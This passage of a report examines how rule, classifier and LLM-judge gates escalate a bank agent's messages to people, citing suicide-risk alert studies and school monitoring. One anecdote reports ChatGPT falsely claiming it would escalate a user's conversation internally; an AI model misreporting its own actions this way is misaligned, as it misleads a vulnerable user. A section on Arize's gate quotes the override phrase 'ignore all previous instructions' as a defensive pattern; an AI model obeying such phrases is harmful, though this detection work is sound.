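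The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) doesn't apply to the bank, because it excludes bots used only for customer service. It requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. That number doesn't measure safety, because an operator whose gate misses every crisis would report zero. An earlier draft of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, but the final law does not.

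None of these laws prescribes a kind of gate, but the AI Act gives simple rules an advantage because it covers only AI systems. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* reports that the Commission excludes systems based solely on rules that people defined. The boundary is uncertain, because the European Commission says the guidelines are not binding, and Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticises them as contradictory on this point. The 2026 regulation also lists expert systems, which can consist of hand-written rules, among the types of AI. Even if a rule gate falls outside the AI Act, the agent behind it is still an AI system, and the GDPR covers automated decisions however the software makes them.

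SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify. A keyword list with measured recall seems more likely to qualify than an untested LLM judge.

### A record for every decision

The same record can serve all three kinds of gate. The bank should create one for every message, including those that go to the agent. The example is for "My card was stolen".

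| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Message | Number 48213, 1 December 2026, 09:14 |
| Exact input | Link to the stored text and anything else the gate read |
| Version | Rules: list 41. Classifier: weights 7 and embedding model 3. Judge: dated model version and prompt 12 |
| Settings | Rules: order of checks. Classifier: threshold. Judge: temperature, output limit and voting rule |
| Evidence | Rules: "stolen" within five words of "card", no match cancelled. Classifier: score. Judge: raw answer and label probabilities |
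| Fault | None (otherwise a timeout, unreadable answer or failed translation) |
| Verdict | Escalate |
| Reason for human review | Gate's verdict (otherwise random sample or complaint) |
| Reviewer | Name, authority to block cards, time of decision |
| Outcome | Theft confirmed, card blocked |

The reviewer's entry matters because an organisation chart does not prove that anyone oversaw the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers a review and where the case goes.

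The stored text is the most sensitive part of the record, and data protection rules may require the bank to delete it before the rest. Nobody can rerun the decision without the text, so the bank should finish its checks before deleting it.

### Why the bank must also read messages the gate passed

Even with complete records, the bank can't find misses if nobody reads the messages that went to the agent. Reviewers see false alarms every day, but a missed theft looks like any other routine message in the log. The bank therefore has to send reviewers a random sample of the messages that went to the agent.

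The sample needs to be large. The example gate passes 98,060 of 100,000 messages, including 50 sensitive ones it should have caught. A random sample of 500 passed messages would contain no misses about three times in four. If it contains none, then by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of passed messages (588) could still be misses, and recall could be as low as 62%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the bank would need to find no misses in a sample of about 2,800 messages, which would cost $14,000 to review.

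A team can find more misses per message read by also reviewing messages that nearly triggered the gate, such as those with scores just below the threshold or with cancelled matches. If reviewers read a random tenth of these and find 3 misses, the whole group probably contains about 30. The team still needs the random sample, because some sensitive messages, such as "someone else is spending my money", trigger no rule and may get a low score from a classifier.

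Reviewers should not know what the gate decided, as in the random sample of the Ash audit. The bank can mix some escalated messages into the sample so that reviewers don't come to expect every message to be harmless.

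## Does the escalated message reach a person who can act?

A gate that escalates a message only puts that message in a queue. If nobody reads the queue until morning, or the person who reads it can't block a card, the customer is no better off than if the gate had missed the message. Li, Huang and colleagues, in *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (2026), call this gap between alert and action the most neglected problem in their field. They know of no published trial in adolescents that measured how long an alert takes to produce a response. An October 2026 study of the mental-health chatbot Sona gives some figures for adults.

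### What happened after 365 alerts

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) recruited US adults online and recorded what happened after each alert. In the first phase, only a fixed rule could trigger an alert. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and any score of 1 or more on item 9 triggered an alert. Item 9 asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The chatbot did not word the question or score the answer.

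The second phase, with new participants, kept the rule and added Claude Opus 4.7 as a classifier. It read each transcript after the conversation ended and looked for suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. Glasner and colleagues call it a classifier, but it worked from written instructions, as an LLM judge does. Neither trigger could hold back the chatbot's reply, so neither was strictly a gate.

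Both triggers posted to a Slack channel that clinicians watched. The first clinician to take a case marked it with an "eyes" emoji, then phoned the participant and asked four screening questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who answered yes to any of them got a fifth question, about current suicidal thoughts. The software kept prompting the clinicians until they documented an outcome.

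| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Alerts | 81, all from the rule | 284: 234 from the rule, 50 from the classifier |
| People with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Mean time to first outreach | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Completed assessments | 22 | 71, from 53 people |
| Negative, non-acute, acute | 15, 7, 0 | 30, 40, 1 |

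The clinicians were quick, but most people didn't respond. The 11.5-minute figure covers only the 91 alerts whose delay could be calculated, and the longest of those delays was 58 minutes.

Phase 2 had more alerts partly because participants had to have at least mild depression or anxiety and were followed for 30 days. Clinicians also began sending text messages, which accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. Of the 56 people in phase 1 who got an email after not answering the phone, only 2 replied to it.

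The share of sensitive cases that a person deals with is the gate's recall multiplied by the contact rate, which is the share of people reached. With a recall of 95% and phase 2's contact rate of 42%, a person deals with 40% of sensitive cases. Raising recall to 99% would add less than 2 percentage points, while raising the contact rate to 60% would add 17. A bank should reach a larger share of people than Sona did, because a customer with a stolen card wants to talk to someone and may still be in the chat when a person joins.

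In the one acute case, the participant first triggered the rule at the start of the study, and clinicians couldn't reach them by phone, email or text. A month later the participant triggered it again, didn't answer the phone but replied to a text, and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police met the participant, who denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital.

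The 30 negative assessments aren't all false alarms, because item 9 also picks up passive thoughts of being better off dead, which the clinicians' questions may not. But Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold of 1 produces many calls for each emergency. They suggest asking the clinicians' questions digitally first and calling immediately only for acute answers.

### Why ask everyone and also read the conversations

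The rule depends on a question that everyone gets, so it can identify people who would never raise the subject themselves. It uses a number from a form, so misspellings and indirect wording don't affect it. The service can also choose when to ask. Sona gave the questionnaire while clinicians were on duty, and only 3 of the rule's 234 alerts came on a weekend.

However, people can skip the question or deny having such thoughts. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes health systems where doing either may end the screening. Sona's participants knew that a positive answer could lead to a call, which gave some a reason to answer 0. The rule also detects nothing between questionnaires.

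The classifier can detect what people volunteer at any time. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A classifier might detect such a disclosure even if the same person would answer 0 on a form. It can't detect suicidal thoughts that someone never mentions, and its alerts can come at any hour. Eight of the 50 alerts came at a weekend, when Sona had no regular clinical cover.

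In phase 2, the rule identified 133 people at the start, and another 39 had their first alert later. The published totals don't show how many of those 39 the classifier alone identified, so we don't know how much it added.

Glasner and colleagues also tested the classifier on outside conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It raised an alert on all 58 conversations with ongoing active suicidal thoughts and raised no alert on 307 of 309 negatives. With only 58 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The negatives were "strict", meaning they contained neither a confirmed crisis nor a weaker warning sign. The test therefore left out borderline conversations, where a classifier is most likely to go wrong, so specificity in real use is probably below the 99.4% measured here.

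In the trial, clinicians looked for missed disclosures only among participants who had scored on item 9 or triggered an alert. They would not have checked someone who answered 0 and gave a hint that the classifier missed. The paper says that the rate of missed disclosures is unknown. Its authors are affiliated with the company behind Sona, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

### How many reviewers a gate needs

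The daily workload is the number of messages per day, times the share escalated, times the average minutes per review. Suppose the bank's 100,000 messages arrive over ten days, or 10,000 a day, and 1% are sensitive. Suppose also that the gate's recall is 95% and a review takes ten minutes on average.

If specificity falls from 99% to 97%, false alarms triple from 99 to 297 a day. The gate still catches the same 95 sensitive messages, so the total workload doubles. The waits in the table come from Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, and assume that messages arrive at random around the clock.

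| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations a day | 194 | 392 |
| Hours of review a day | 32 | 65 |
| Average wait, two reviewers on duty | 8 minutes | The queue keeps growing |
| Average wait, three on duty | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Average wait, four on duty | Under 1 minute | 3 minutes |

Two reviewers on duty day and night provide 48 hours of work a day. That is enough for the first gate, but the second gate needs 65, so its backlog grows every day. A third reviewer raises the total to 72 hours, which covers the work but leaves so little slack that customers wait half an hour. A bank that staffs for the average workload will therefore have long queues. Real messages also cluster at certain hours, which makes the waits longer.

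The proportional effect is larger when sensitive messages are rarer. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same fall in specificity nearly triples escalations, from 109 to 309 a day.

Each crisis case takes longer because clinicians have to keep trying to reach people who don't answer. Sona's protocol allowed up to three more calls over three days. At phase 2's rate, a service with 10,000 similar users would get about 146 alerts a day, though the people in that phase were chosen for their symptoms and most of the alerts came from a question that everyone was asked.

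Raising the alert threshold cuts the workload quickly. Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, applied a model that predicts suicide attempts from health records to 1.4 million mental-health visits at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Alerting on the top 5% of scores would have produced a median of 162 alerts a day, compared with 14 for the top 1% and 4 for the top 0.5%. But even the 5% threshold caught just 41% of the visits followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days.

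Limiting alerts to each patient's first visit reduced them from 162 to 2. This saves a lot of work but would miss anyone whose risk rose later.

### Do false alarms make reviewers careless?

Hospitals have studied this for years as "alert fatigue". In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on devices that alert nurses, 30 of 48 studies reported mainly negative effects of alerts, though this count does not measure how large the effects were. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alerts or switch them off.

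Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, estimated these effects from 1.27 million on-screen reminders sent to 112 primary-care clinicians. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by another 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

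The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, which is some evidence against Axelsson's expectation that people gradually learn to ignore alarms. The study was observational, so clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways too.

A service should add a repeat alert to the person's existing case and move the case up the queue if nobody has reached them yet. Sona's 284 alerts in phase 2 came from 172 people, so grouping them by person would have shortened the list. Deleting the repeats would have lost the acute case, which came to light on a repeat alert after the first attempt at contact had failed.

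How an alert appears also affects whether staff act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two ways to warn clinicians in neurology clinics about patients whom a model rated at high risk of a suicide attempt. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of 289 visits when a pop-up interrupted them, and in 4% of 307 visits when the warning was an icon in the patient's record. A bank that only adds escalated messages to a dashboard should expect staff to overlook many of them.

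Pop-ups annoy people when they appear at the wrong moment. Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for some other purpose. The bank could reserve pop-ups for messages that can't wait, such as a report of a theft in progress, and send them to someone whose only job at that hour is to answer them.

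### What school alerts lead to

Gaggle, one of the main suppliers of algorithmic alerts to American schools, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. Its algorithm scans what students write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle's staff check what the algorithm flags and alert the school if the matter might be serious.

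Many false alarms get through this check. Lurye (2025) analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

More than a third of the alerts were still worth having. At the bank's costs this would be excellent precision, but in a school a false alarm can seriously harm the student. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl who made an offensive joke in a chat with friends was arrested the same morning, strip-searched and held overnight, according to her mother. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, but Lurye doesn't report how many of those were justified.

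The harm in these cases depended on how adults responded to an alert. A low threshold for escalating messages is safe only if the first response is mild, such as a conversation with a counsellor, and someone who has read the context decides whether to take stronger action.

Schools may also lack the staff to give that response. Vancouver, Washington, paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor. Within a year, the software had sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students, a tenth of the district. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a RAND study of such software, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention without enough counsellors. No independent research shows that the software reduces suicides or violence, though school officials credit it with catching real threats.

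Reviewers need time to read escalated messages and the authority to act on them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the alleged shooter in a Canadian mass shooting. If the claims are true, more accurate detection would not have helped, because staff had already found the risk but lacked the authority to act on it.

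### What to tell users

Sona told participants before the questionnaire that a member of the care team might contact them. Several of the seven people Glasner and colleagues interviewed were still surprised when a person called, including some who remembered the notice. Most were pleased. One suggested a separate page at sign-up saying "we might call you if we think it's necessary", and another wanted to know how long the wait would be. A third felt uneasy about giving emergency contacts to a stranger on the phone.

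Telling people that they are monitored can also lead them to hide things. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that students find workarounds once they know that the software flags them. A student in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Keeping the monitoring secret can do more damage. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student confidentiality without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle, which then alerted officials to what the student had written. The school board dropped the software in 2023 after hearing about this case and about another student who had been outed to unsupportive parents by an alert.

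OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more open arrangement. Adult users can name a contact, who must accept the role, and OpenAI may notify that person if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. When the monitoring system detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the notice, with a target of under an hour. The notice gives the general reason but no chat text.

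Such an arrangement protects only people who have set it up. Parents of teenagers get alerts only if they have linked their accounts, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts failed to reach parents.

The agent must also not promise human follow-up before the message has been handed over. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) examined the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into almost a month of delusions. When Brooks asked to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation internally for review. A bank can prevent this by letting only the ticketing software send the message "a colleague will contact you", after it has created the ticket.

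### What the agent should do while nobody answers

In phase 2 of the Sona study, clinicians never reached 99 of the 172 people with alerts. Of those 99, 55 kept using the chatbot and had 546 more conversations with it. In those conversations, the chatbot could have asked whether they had seen the missed call, or offered a text message or a scheduled call instead. Glasner and colleagues propose studying such prompts.

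People also need help that doesn't depend on the service's own staff. When someone scored on item 9, Sona immediately showed them the number for the 988 crisis line, which is open at all hours. Its classifier couldn't provide immediate help because it ran only after the conversation ended. During the conversation, the chatbot itself had to respond to disclosures and ask about safety when several warning signs occurred together.

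For the bank, the best stopgap is an action that is quick and easy to undo. If a customer reports a stolen card at 3 a.m., the software can offer to freeze it at once and leave the refund decision to a person in the morning. The reply should give the time that person will be available and a phone number staffed at night. The agent can still explain opening hours, but it should not change the customer's address or raise a transfer limit while a theft report is open.

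If nobody takes a case within a set time, the software should pass it to someone else. Gaggle phones school officials directly when danger seems imminent, and in rare cases asks police to check on the student if no one answers. Li and colleagues argue that a model's output alone should never trigger an emergency dispatch or a call to parents. In Sona's acute case, a clinician exchanged texts with the participant before asking for a welfare check.

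Average response times can hide the hours when nobody is on duty. Sona's clinicians covered five days a week, and the longest delay in the published average is under an hour, so that average probably leaves out most of the 11 weekend alerts. A bank should report its waits separately for nights and weekends. It can also send its gate a test message about a stolen card at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long a person who can block the card takes to reply.

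## When do hard-coded rules do better, and how can the kinds be combined?

Rules work best when an organisation can state exactly which cases need a person and a program can check for them without interpreting language. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti demonstrate this most clearly in *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (2026), although they tested forms about new employees rather than customer messages.

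### A test on onboarding forms

A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic profiles of new employees and confirmed that they resembled its real cases. Each profile was a set of fields, such as role, seniority, employment type and level of data access. A language model had to choose one of three routes for each profile: "standard", "enhanced" or "human approval required". The company's policy was short:

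- A manager, executive or contractor with high data access needs human approval.
- Anyone else with high data access, and any other contractor, needs at least the enhanced route.
- All other employees can take the standard route.

Under this policy, 43 of the profiles needed human approval. Pacella and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, first alone and then with a floor rule, a hard-coded minimum level of escalation that a model may raise but not lower.

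| Setup | Caught (of 43) | False alarms (of 123) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 | 10 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor rule | 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 with the floor rule | 43 | 8 | 95% |

On its own, Qwen2.5 escalated none of the profiles. Its accuracy was 74% because 123 of the 166 profiles needed no approval. It chose the enhanced route for all 43 sensitive profiles, which was one step too low. Its stated reason in one case was that a supervisor's role, seniority and data access made the case risky, and that the enhanced route would add controls without further human approval. Llama 3.1 escalated all 43 sensitive profiles, but also 10 that didn't need approval.

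### Why a floor rule works

Rank the routes from least to most cautious. Let *m* be the model's proposal, *f* the minimum that the policy requires, and *g* the final route. Then

*g* = max(*m*, *f*).

*g* is the higher of *f* and the level the model proposes, so it can't be lower than *f*. If the policy requires human approval, *f* is the highest level, so the model's proposal makes no difference. If the model's answer is unreadable, the program uses the policy's route, which is also at least *f*. When several rules apply, *f* is the strictest of their minimums, so a new rule can't weaken an old one.

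The bank could use three levels: the agent, a reviewer and the fraud team.

| Message | Policy minimum | Model's proposal | Final route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please refund this (form amount: $4,000) | Reviewer | Agent | Reviewer |
| Someone else is spending my money | Agent | Fraud team | Fraud team |
| I'm lost, where are the card settings? | Fraud team | Agent | Fraud team |

In the first row, the rule corrects the model's error, and in the second, the model catches a theft that no rule covers. The third row is a false alarm from the rule that looks for "lost" near "card". The model classifies the message correctly but can't lower the route set by the rule. The bank should therefore set a floor only for conditions it is willing to escalate every time.

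A floor can't remove the model's false alarms either, because it never lowers a route. Llama 3.1 had 8 false alarms with the floor and 10 without it, but this difference is probably due to the model's answers varying between runs.

### What the experiment supports

Pacella and colleagues took the floor rule and the correct answers from the same policy, so the system with the floor was certain to catch all 43. They acknowledge this and treat the result as a check that the software works. The rules alone also scored 100%, so neither model improved the decision, and Llama 3.1 made it worse by adding false alarms. In one run with Qwen2.5, the rules made most of the decisions, as the floor changed 143 of the 166 routes, 43 of them to human approval and 100 from standard to enhanced.

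Pacella and colleagues accept that a plain rule would be enough here. They are concerned that companies are handing such decisions to agents anyway. Their design still lets the model choose where the policy allows discretion.

The models' results without the floor are more informative, but the test was hard because the prompt never mentioned the policy. The prompt listed the three routes, and its only hint was to prefer cautious ones for people with elevated data access. Qwen2.5 did choose a route more cautious than "standard" for every sensitive profile. A new employee with the same instructions couldn't have known what the policy required.

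This experiment doesn't compare rules with an LLM judge, because the prompt left out the written policy that a judge would receive. To make that comparison, Pacella and colleagues would need to add the policy to the prompt and rerun the models. If Qwen2.5 still missed many of the 43, the case against relying on a model would be much stronger.

Also, all the sensitive profiles belonged to team leaders or supervisors, so Qwen2.5 may have made much the same mistake 43 times. Both models are small by current standards.

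The most important limit for the bank is that every input was a structured field, so nobody had to work out from a sentence whether a person was a contractor. If a model must first extract the field from a customer's message, the formula still holds, but *f* may be wrong. For example, if triage fails to flag a theft, as it could in the freeCodeCamp design, the policy minimum stays at "agent" and the floor gives the customer no protection. Pacella and colleagues exclude such extraction errors from their guarantee, along with false inputs, mistakes in the policy and prompt injection.

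The experiment is good evidence for putting exact conditions into code, but it doesn't show whether rules or models are better at reading free text.

### When rules are the better choice

A condition suits a hard-coded rule if people can apply it without judgement, such as "the disputed amount is over $1,000". "The customer seems to be under pressure" is unsuitable because employees would have to interpret the message. The bank can check a condition by having two employees apply it to the same 100 cases. If they disagree on more than a few, the wording isn't exact enough to turn into code.

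The rule also needs data the bank can trust. If the customer types in the disputed amount, someone who knows the limit can enter $999. The amount in the bank's own transaction records is much harder to fake. The questionnaire rule in the Sona study depended on a number users supplied, so anyone who wanted to avoid a call could answer 0.

When law or company policy requires an escalation, a high average success rate isn't good enough. Pacella and colleagues give the example of identity checks on new bank customers, where a politically exposed person, such as a senior official, must get at least enhanced checks. If the bank's records already contain that status, a rule can apply the requirement to everyone who has it, while a model that is right 99% of the time would miss one in a hundred of them. The rule's decisions are also easier to trace and repeat, though the bank still has to show that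 the recorded status is accurate.

Rules can also be the only realistic option when there are too few examples to train a classifier. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) tried to build a classifier that rates the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the most widely spoken language in Rwanda. The project had 165 sentences written by people, but its own standard required 3,000. A program can expand those 165 into hundreds of thousands of training examples by varying the greeting, the time and the closing line, but that adds no new ways to describe a symptom. A model trained on this uniform text changed its output on 31.5% of inputs when only the capitalisation changed, and on 21% after a single typo.

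A short list of danger signs needs no training data, and a rule gate that converts text to lower case isn't affected by capitals. But the list does need people with medical knowledge who speak the language. No clinician had checked any of KinyaMed's labels, and an unchecked word list would have the same problem.

Finally, rules suit changes that can't wait. Suppose the bank learns that a new scam sends money to a particular account. It can add the account number to its rules within minutes, without retraining a classifier or editing a judge's policy. A new floor rule can only raise a message's route, so it can't cause new misses, as editing a policy can. The bank can therefore switch it on immediately and check for false alarms afterwards.

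### When a model is the better choice

Models are better when whether a message needs a human depends on its meaning. Customers can report a theft in too many ways for anyone to list, and the same words can appear in a report of a real theft or a question about travel insurance. Models are also better for messages that make sense only when read with earlier ones, and for messages in several languages, provided the bank has tested the model in each language.

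OpenCouch's *Routing & Classifiers*, from the documentation of a mental-health chatbot, also argues against pattern lists on the grounds that, as a list grows, each new phrase fixes one case but may break another. This is true of lists with exceptions. Adding a trigger phrase can't make the list miss a message it already catches, but it adds false alarms. The writer then adds exceptions to reduce the false alarms, and those exceptions cause misses. For example, the bank's negation check caused it to miss "Can't log in, stolen card".

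A trained classifier makes more sense than an LLM judge when there are plenty of labels and the policy is stable. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, sorted posts from Reddit and Twitter into nine categories, including suicidal thoughts. A classifier trained on 42,622 posts missed 40 of the 2,000 suicidal ones. GPT-4o mini missed 650 with only a prompt and 181 after fine-tuning. However, the labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its author said, and no clinician assessed anyone. The classifier may have learned the style of each forum, which a model with only a prompt could not do.

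### What happens to the errors when two gates work together

Suppose the bank's rule gate catches 60% of sensitive messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, while its model catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. Of the 100,000 messages, 1,000 are sensitive, so the rules miss 400 and the model misses 100.

If the bank escalates a message when either gate flags it, the result depends on how many of the model's 100 misses the rules catch. If they catch none, recall stays at 90%. If they catch all of them, it reaches 100%. If the two gates' errors are independent, the rules catch 60 of the 100, and recall is

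1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 96%.

Alternatively, the bank can use keyword rules to choose which messages the model sees. A message then reaches a person only if both the rules and the model flag it, so recall can't exceed the rules' 60%. Recall is at least 50%, and is 54% if the rules' errors and the model's are independent.

The table assumes independent errors and uses the bank's costs of $5 per review and $5,000 per miss.

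| Design | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Cost of reviews and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 600 | 400 | 990 | $2.01 million |
| Model alone | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | $514,000 |
| Escalate if either flags | 960 | 40 | 2,950 | $220,000 |
| Model sees only what the rules flag | 540 | 460 | 20 | $2.30 million |

The last design needs the fewest model calls, but it has the most serious drawback because it misses 360 more sensitive messages than the model alone. At $2.70 per thousand calls, it saves about $266 compared with showing the model every message.

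Yu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*, used this design to look for exaggerated wording in 13,060 social media posts. Keyword patterns filtered out 86% of the posts, and GPT-4o mini read the rest. Compared with human labels, the whole system's recall was 51%. That figure doesn't separate the patterns' misses from the model's, but the model couldn't catch anything in posts the patterns had filtered out.

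When an exception cancels a keyword match in their system, the post still goes to the model, which checks whether the cancellation was right. This step is worth copying. In the bank's gate, the model would check "Can't log in, stolen card" even after an exception had cancelled the keyword match.

Choosing messages by keyword works much better with a very broad list. Cerebral's list of 275 terms caught at least 95% of known crises and still filtered out about 90% of messages before the classifier ran. This raises the maximum share of crises the combined system can catch from 60% to at least 95%, but someone has to build the list and keep checking what it misses.

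The 96% for "either flags" is probably too high, because the two gates' errors won't be independent. "My card was stolen" is easy for both gates, and a vague hint is hard for both. Rules add more when they use information the model isn't given, such as account records. To measure the benefit, the bank can run both gates on the same 300 labelled sensitive messages, of which the model would miss about 30. If the rules catch 18 of those 30, the independence assumption is about right, and if they catch 2, the rules add little.

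The extra false alarms in the table cost about $4,900, so even one additional catch would cover that cost. But false alarms add up as the bank adds gates. Five gates that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, independently, would together flag 4.9%, or about 4,850 messages. Adding a gate in this way can never lower recall, so a bank that judges the combination by recall alone will approve every addition. Similarly, the acceptance test in the Bayizere project measured only recall for critical cases, and it passed a model that labelled nearly every urgent case as critical.

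Averaging two models' scores can miss messages that would be caught by escalating whenever either model flags one. Kallstenius and colleagues gave their classifier a weight of 60% and the fine-tuned LLM's chosen label a weight of 40%. This blend missed 37 suicidal posts, against 40 for the classifier alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM can outvote a correct classifier. If the classifier gives "suicidal" a probability of 0.8 but the LLM chooses "not suicidal", then "suicidal" scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and "not suicidal" scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52, so the post counts as not suicidal. Flagging every post that either model called suicidal would have missed at most 40, and only about 4 if the two models' errors were independent, but it would have raised more false alarms.

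### Four published designs

Published systems divide the work between rules and models in different ways. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* and Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails* are tutorials from software companies. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) is a safety test for chatbots that support family caregivers, and it uses rules and an LLM judge to grade their replies. *Crisis Gate* explains how OpenCouch, a mental-health chatbot, screens each message.

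The last column applies each design to the bank's example, with rules that catch 60% and a model that catches 90%.

| Design | What the rules do | What the model reads | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Raise the model's verdict to "block" | Every text | 90% to 100% |
| Arize | Block on strong patterns, pass texts with no pattern | Texts with only a weak pattern | At most 60% |
| InvisibleBench | Settle clear violations | Everything else | 90% to 100% |
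| OpenCouch | Nothing at the detection stage | Every message | 90% |

Temporal's example is a moderation system that labels posts "safe", "review" or "block". In one case, the model labels a post "safe" even though it invites readers to email the writer. A single-level floor rule against email addresses raises the verdict to "block", and the log keeps the model's original verdict and reason.

The bank would need to change two things before copying Temporal's version. First, a rule match also turns "review" into "block", so the person due to review the post may never see it. The bank's highest level has to be review by a person. Second, the rules run only after the model has answered, so if the model call keeps failing, even a post with a banned word gets no verdict. Running the rules first would avoid this.

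Arize's gate checks messages for attempts to override an agent's instructions. A strong pattern, such as "ignore all previous instructions", blocks the message. A weak one, such as "ignore" or "bypass" on its own, sends the message to an LLM judge. Arize compared three versions on 13 messages, three of them attacks. Blocking on any pattern stopped all three attacks but also three ordinary support questions, including one about how to override a default shipping address. Blocking only on strong patterns missed one attack. The version with the judge stopped all three attacks and blocked no ordinary questions.

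All three attacks contained a listed word, so the test couldn't reveal the design's main weakness, which is that an attack without one passes unread. Three catches out of three are also compatible with a true miss rate of 63%. Arize's choice makes more sense for its own purpose than for the bank's, because each judge call adds delay and a customer who is wrongly blocked gets no help. At the bank, a customer who is wrongly flagged reaches a person, which is a much milder mistake.

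Madad uses patterns such as "you have [condition]" to find replies in which a chatbot makes a diagnosis. The patterns catch 60% to 70% of violations, and an LLM judge checks the replies they don't flag. The gate for school pupils, with its middle band of uncertain messages, works in a similar order. In this design, the judge can catch violations that the patterns miss, whereas Arize's judge sees only messages that match a pattern.

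According to Madad, the patterns save about 40% of LLM calls without reducing accuracy. The bank's rules flag only 1,590 of 100,000 messages, so skipping the model for those would save just 1.6% of calls. The main reason for the bank to run rules first is that they still work when the model is down.

GiveCare's *Methodology* describes a later version of the same test, in which word lists catch clear failures and LLMs check the less obvious ones. This version's decisions on serious failures matched human labels in all 60 test conversations, though by the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%.

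Madad also argues that services for caregivers need rule-based crisis detection. The four chatbots in the 2025 test scored only 12% to 45% on safety, which is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's own reply. But Madad didn't test rules on users' messages. Keyword rules should catch "I want to die" but would probably miss "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this", which is the kind of hint the chatbots missed most often.

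For the bank, the best combination is to escalate every message that matches an exact rule and have a model read all messages to catch others that need a human. An ambiguous word such as "lost" can lower the model's threshold for escalating, but it shouldn't force an escalation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends the same principle for self-improving agents whose changes an LLM reviews, with a mechanical rejection overriding the LLM's approval, "never the reverse". It also lists three kinds of judging error that it has no mechanical fix for, so rules can't make up for every weakness of a model.

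### What should happen when the model fails?

In OpenCouch, a model rates each message from 0 (safe) to 3 (imminent danger), and fixed code sends levels 2 and 3 to a crisis reply, whatever else the model recommends. If the model call fails, the software retries it or shows an error instead of falling back on keywords. OpenCouch argues that a failed safety check should be visible and that brittle pattern matching shouldn't quietly replace it. However, the project's home page still describes the check as patterns plus a model.

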